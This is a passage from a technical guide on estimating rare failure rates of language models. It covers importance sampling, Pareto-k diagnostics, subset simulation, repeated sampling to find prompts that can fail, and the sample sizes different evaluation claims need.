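If the proposal makes a particular failure 1,000 times as likely as the target does, each occurrence counts for one-thousandth of a failure. The estimate is correct on average as long as the proposal can produce every failure that the target can.

Its variance is

Var(P̂) = P(w̄ − P)/n,

where P is the true rate and w̄ is the average weight of the target's own failures. Direct sampling corresponds to w̄ = 1. A w̄ of 0.01 therefore reduces the number of samples needed about 100-fold. The variance would be zero if every failure had a weight of exactly P, which happens when the proposal produces only failures, in the same proportions as the target. Evaluators can't sample from that ideal proposal but can try to approximate it.

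Angell and colleagues used a modified copy of the target as the proposal. To control the size of the weights, they could mix the proposal's probabilities with the target's at each token. They could also switch to the target after the first few tokens, so that the later probabilities cancel and only the first tokens affect the weight. They chose the settings using outputs for 10% of the queries and the cross-entropy method, which looks for the available proposal closest to the ideal one. They used the same proposal for every query.

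This required 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling, which corresponds to a w̄ of about 0.05 to 0.1. For example, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. For each of 313 queries on five models, they compared estimates from 1,000 proposal samples with estimates from 10,000 direct samples, and most agreed well.

The check becomes weak once a query's failure probability falls to about one in 10,000, because 10,000 direct samples then contain only one failure on average. Angell and colleagues also left out queries with no failures in the direct sample. A query with a true probability of one in 100,000 has about a 10% chance of failing at least once and entering the comparison. If it does, its direct estimate is at least ten times too high. The method produced estimates as low as 5 in a trillion, which no feasible direct sample could confirm.

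Kim and colleagues applied importance sampling to prompts instead of outputs. They generated about 100,000 versions of each of nine school mathematics problems by changing names and numbers. Failures were concentrated in a few versions. For one problem, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures involved the fraction 2/7. Their method learned which values led to failures and sampled those more often. To limit the importance weights, they drew a share λ of the prompts from the original distribution, so no weight exceeds 1/λ, or 10 when λ = 0.1.

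Mixing token by token gives a much looser limit on the weight, because the per-token factors multiply. If half of each token's probability comes from the target, the weight can double at each token, so the limit is about 1,000 after ten tokens and 10^30 after 100.

The savings ranged from none to 156-fold. The largest was for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on a problem where "failure" meant a wrong majority vote among 16 answers. With votes of four answers, the saving on the same problem almost disappeared, because random errors spread the failures over more versions. Kim and colleagues reported only settings whose 99% intervals contained the true rate in 98 to 100 of 100 repetitions. They could check this because they had already measured the true rate at great expense. An evaluator who doesn't know the true rate can't select settings this way, so the largest savings are best cases.

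The method distinguished models that an ordinary benchmark would not. On one problem, gpt-oss-20b was wrong 0.025% of the time and Qwen2.5-Math-7B was wrong 0.061% of the time. In a test of 1,000 versions of that problem, we would expect less than one error from either model.

### Precise estimates that miss most failures

Importance sampling moves the tail problem from the severity scores to the weights. Suppose a target fails once in 10,000 outputs, and its failures take two equally common forms. The proposal produces the first form half the time, so each occurrence has a weight of 0.0001. It produces the second form once in a million outputs, so each occurrence has a weight of 50.

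A sample of 1,000 proposal outputs will contain about 500 failures of the first form and almost certainly none of the second. The estimated rate is then 0.5 in 10,000, which is half the true rate, even though the 95% interval is only about 0.47 to 0.53 in 10,000. About one sample in 1,000 will include a failure of the second form, raising the estimate to 5%, 500 times the true rate. The estimates are correct on average only because this rare overestimate balances the usual underestimates. The true w̄ is about 25, so this proposal is 25 times less efficient than direct sampling, but evaluators cannot tell this from a typical sample.

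Drawing a tenth of the outputs from the target would reduce the second form's weight from 50 to about 8.5. The occasional overestimate would be smaller, but 99.4% of samples would still miss that form.

Reichherzer and colleagues found real cases of this. They wanted to know how often fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B still wrote code with a known security weakness. They constructed a family of models indexed by a number α, with the fine-tuned model at α = −1, an earlier version at α = 0, and more frequent failures at higher α. They drew 1,024 outputs at one high α and used this batch to estimate the failure rates at 0 and −1 in two ways. One was importance sampling. The other extrapolated the logarithm of the failure rate along a straight line:

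log P(β) ≈ log P(α*) + (β − α*) × s,

where α* is the value at which they sampled and β is the value of interest. The slope s is the average, over the failures in the batch, of how fast each output's log-probability changes with α. In their introductory example, 124 of the 1,024 outputs at α* = 4.5 were failures. Extrapolating to −1 covers 5.5 units, so an error of 0.1 in the slope would change the estimated rate by a factor of 1.7.

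They compared both methods with direct counts for 41 combinations of task and model. The extrapolated rate was within a factor of three of the direct count in 37 of them. Importance sampling also worked well for short expressions, where failures take a single form. A version with a separately chosen proposal was the most accurate method for these expressions, but it needed about four times as many labelled outputs. Results were more mixed for whole functions, where failures take several forms. The table gives four of those cases. "Overlap" is the share of directly sampled failures whose code also appeared among the failures in the batch.

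| Direct count | Overlap | Importance sampling, relative to direct rate | 95% interval | Extrapolation, relative to direct rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 failures, 1.2 in 10,000 | 0% | 0.013 | 0.008 to 0.020 | 1.31 |
| 5 failures, 1.0 in 10,000 | 0% | 11 | 0.19 to 52 | 0.86 |
| 8 failures, 0.8 in 10,000 | 12% | 0.041 | 0.021 to 0.091 | 0.12 |
| 20 failures, 39 in 10,000 | 90% | 1.32 | 0.85 to 2.11 | 5.03 |

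In the first case, the importance-sampling estimate was 77 times too low, and its interval was far below the direct rate. In the second, a single rare failure carried most of the weight and made the estimate 11 times too high. Extrapolation did much better in both cases because it doesn't need the batch to contain the target's own failures. But it assumes a straight line, and its estimates were eight times too low in the third case and five times too high in the fourth. All the evidence comes from one eight-billion-parameter model and short pieces of code.

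An evaluator can guard against large underestimates by sampling a moderate number of outputs directly. In the first case, the importance-sampling estimate implies a 5% chance of seeing any failure in 30,000 direct outputs. At the failure rate measured by direct sampling, the chance is 97%, so a sample of that size would probably have exposed the error.

### The Pareto-k diagnostic

Fitting a GPD to the weights can also give a warning. Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015), in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, fit it to the largest weights in a sample of S draws and call the estimated shape k̂. k̂ estimates the same shape parameter as ξ, but for the weights instead of the severity scores.

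Weights can have a heavy tail even when neither the target nor the proposal does. Suppose the target is an exponential distribution with mean 1 and the proposal is an exponential distribution with a smaller mean, μ. The proposal rarely produces large values, so they receive large weights, and the weights follow a power law with ξ = 1 − μ. With μ = 1/3, ξ is 2/3 and the variance of the weights is infinite.

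The value of k̂ indicates how far to trust the weighted average.

- Below 0.5, the weights have finite variance and the usual standard error applies, though the error increases as k̂ approaches 0.5.
- Between 0.5 and 0.7, the variance is infinite. Vehtari and colleagues still obtained useful estimates after replacing the largest weights with the values that the fitted GPD would predict for them, which adds some bias but makes the estimate much more stable.
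- Above 0.7, the estimates converged too slowly to be practical and their reported errors were unreliable.
- At 1 or above, the fitted tail has no finite mean.

The limit of 0.7 applies to samples of about 2,200 draws or more. For smaller samples, Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues (2024) lower it to 1 − 1/log₁₀(S) in the journal version of the paper, where S is the number of draws. This gives 0.5 for 100 draws and 0.67 for 1,000.

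The estimate k̂ is also less precise with fewer draws. The 2015 method fits the largest fifth of the weights or the largest 3√S, whichever is fewer, where S is the number of draws. With 1,000 draws, that is about 95 weights. If the true shape is 0.7, the standard error is then about 0.17, so we can't reliably distinguish 0.5 from 0.7. With 100,000 draws, the standard error is about 0.055.

This noise matters less here than in a comparison of two models, because the evaluator is using k̂ only to decide whether to trust an average, not to describe the target's behaviour. If the warning is false, the evaluator draws some extra samples or finds a better proposal unnecessarily.

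However, a low k̂ doesn't show that the estimate is right, because k̂ can reveal large weights only if the sample contains signs of them. In the example with two forms of failure, nearly every sample contains only failures with the same weight of 0.0001, so the observed weights have no heavy tail to detect. The evaluator should also calculate k̂ from the failures' weights, because the weights of harmless outputs don't enter the sum.

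### Reaching rare events in stages

Subset simulation avoids weights by splitting a small probability into a product of larger ones. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used it to estimate how often models produce extremely long or repetitive responses. The method needs only the responses, so they could apply it to commercial models.

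For Claude Sonnet 4.6, they estimated the probability of a response of at least 6,000 tokens. They began with 1,000 random prompts and found the length that the longest tenth of responses reached, 492 tokens. Starting from those 100 prompts, they made small random changes to generate 900 more, keeping only changes whose responses stayed above 492 tokens. The longest tenth of this new set reached 1,022 tokens, and the longest tenth of the next set reached 2,243. In the last set, 23.3% reached 6,000. The estimate is therefore

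0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.233 = 0.000233.

This took 3,700 responses. Direct sampling with the same number would find about one such event. If the prompts within each stage were independent, the standard error would be about 17% of the estimate, and direct sampling would need roughly 140,000 responses to match it. The real error is larger because each prompt resembles the one it came from.

In four tests, the average estimate from five runs fell within the 95% interval from direct sampling. Eshra and colleagues claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities these tests covered. They also note that tied scores can bias the result, because the share above a cut-off may then not be exactly a tenth. The method can also miss failures if the prompts that cause them don't resemble those that cause moderately severe responses.

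The estimates also apply only to the prompts used, which were strings of tokens generated from random numbers with the help of either the model under test or a separate language model. NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 9B wrote at least 20,000 tokens in response to 54.5% of the prompts it helped generate itself, but only 0.93% of those generated with the help of a separate model, Qwen3-0.6B. Eshra and colleagues present these probabilities as a way to compare models on the same prompts, not as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

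### Finding which prompts can fail

Taking more samples per prompt reveals more of the prompts that can fail, but it doesn't systematically change the measured share of outputs that fail. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) sampled Qwen 2.5 7B's responses to 5,694 prompts, five times per prompt in one run and 150 times per prompt in another. The share of unsafe outputs hardly changed, from 7.50% to 7.54%, but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe output rose from 771 to 1,554.

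Of the 4,923 prompts with no failures in five samples, 790 failed at least once in the longer run. Broadwater and Broadwater trained a classifier on the five-sample results to rank the 4,923 prompts by their risk of failure. The top tenth contained 25.4% of the 790, while a random tenth would be expected to contain 10%. Ranking prompts by their similarity to known failures worked almost as well.

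Testing only the top-ranked prompts is an efficient way to find failures, but it doesn't estimate the failure rate for the whole set. The rate among those prompts is higher than the overall rate, and reweighting can't correct the bias if the other prompts had no chance of selection. An evaluator who wants to find failures and estimate their rate should also sample some of the lower-ranked prompts at random, with known probabilities.

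Counts of prompts that fail at least once are also very sensitive to scorer errors. Angell and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of queries when it answered once, choosing the most likely token at each step, and to 74% at least once in 10,000 random samples per query. A scorer that wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless outputs would flag 63% of queries over that many samples even if the model never failed. Evaluators should therefore confirm at least one failure for each prompt they count.

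### Matching the measurement to the claim

The table gives the quantity to measure and the approximate sample size for each kind of claim, using 95% confidence for bounds and 80% power at the 5% significance level for comparisons. The samples are independent prompts with one output each, except where a claim concerns a single prompt.

| Claim | Quantity to report | Sample needed |
|---|---|---|
| Failures above a fixed severity are rarer than p | Exact upper limit on the rate | 3/p outputs with no failures, or 4.7/p with one; three million clean outputs for one in a million |
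| The failure rate is about p | Observed rate with an exact interval | 100/p outputs for a standard error of 10%; one million for one in 10,000 |
| One model fails less often than another | Exact test on the counts, paired if the prompts are the same | About 70 failures in total for a twofold difference |
| One model's worst outputs are more severe on average | Difference in TVaR 0.9, and the share of the total from the largest scores | About 7,500 outputs per model to detect a difference of 20% of the mean excess if the tail is exponential; more if it is heavier |
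| One prompt causes a failure with probability p | Direct rate, or an importance-sampling estimate with k̂ and a direct check | 100/p direct samples for a standard error of 10%; 10 to 20 times fewer in the best-tested cases with importance sampling |
| A prompt that looks safe can fail | At least one failure confirmed by a person | 3/p samples of that prompt for a 95% chance of seeing a failure |
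| The riskiest of n future prompts will fail with probability p | Forecast with its back-test errors | Enough scored prompts to test a forecast of the same relative length |
| Two models' tails thin out at different rates | Difference in ξ, with checks of scale, fit and threshold stability | About 1,570 exceedances per model for a gap of 0.10 near ξ = 0, or 31,400 outputs at q = 0.95 |
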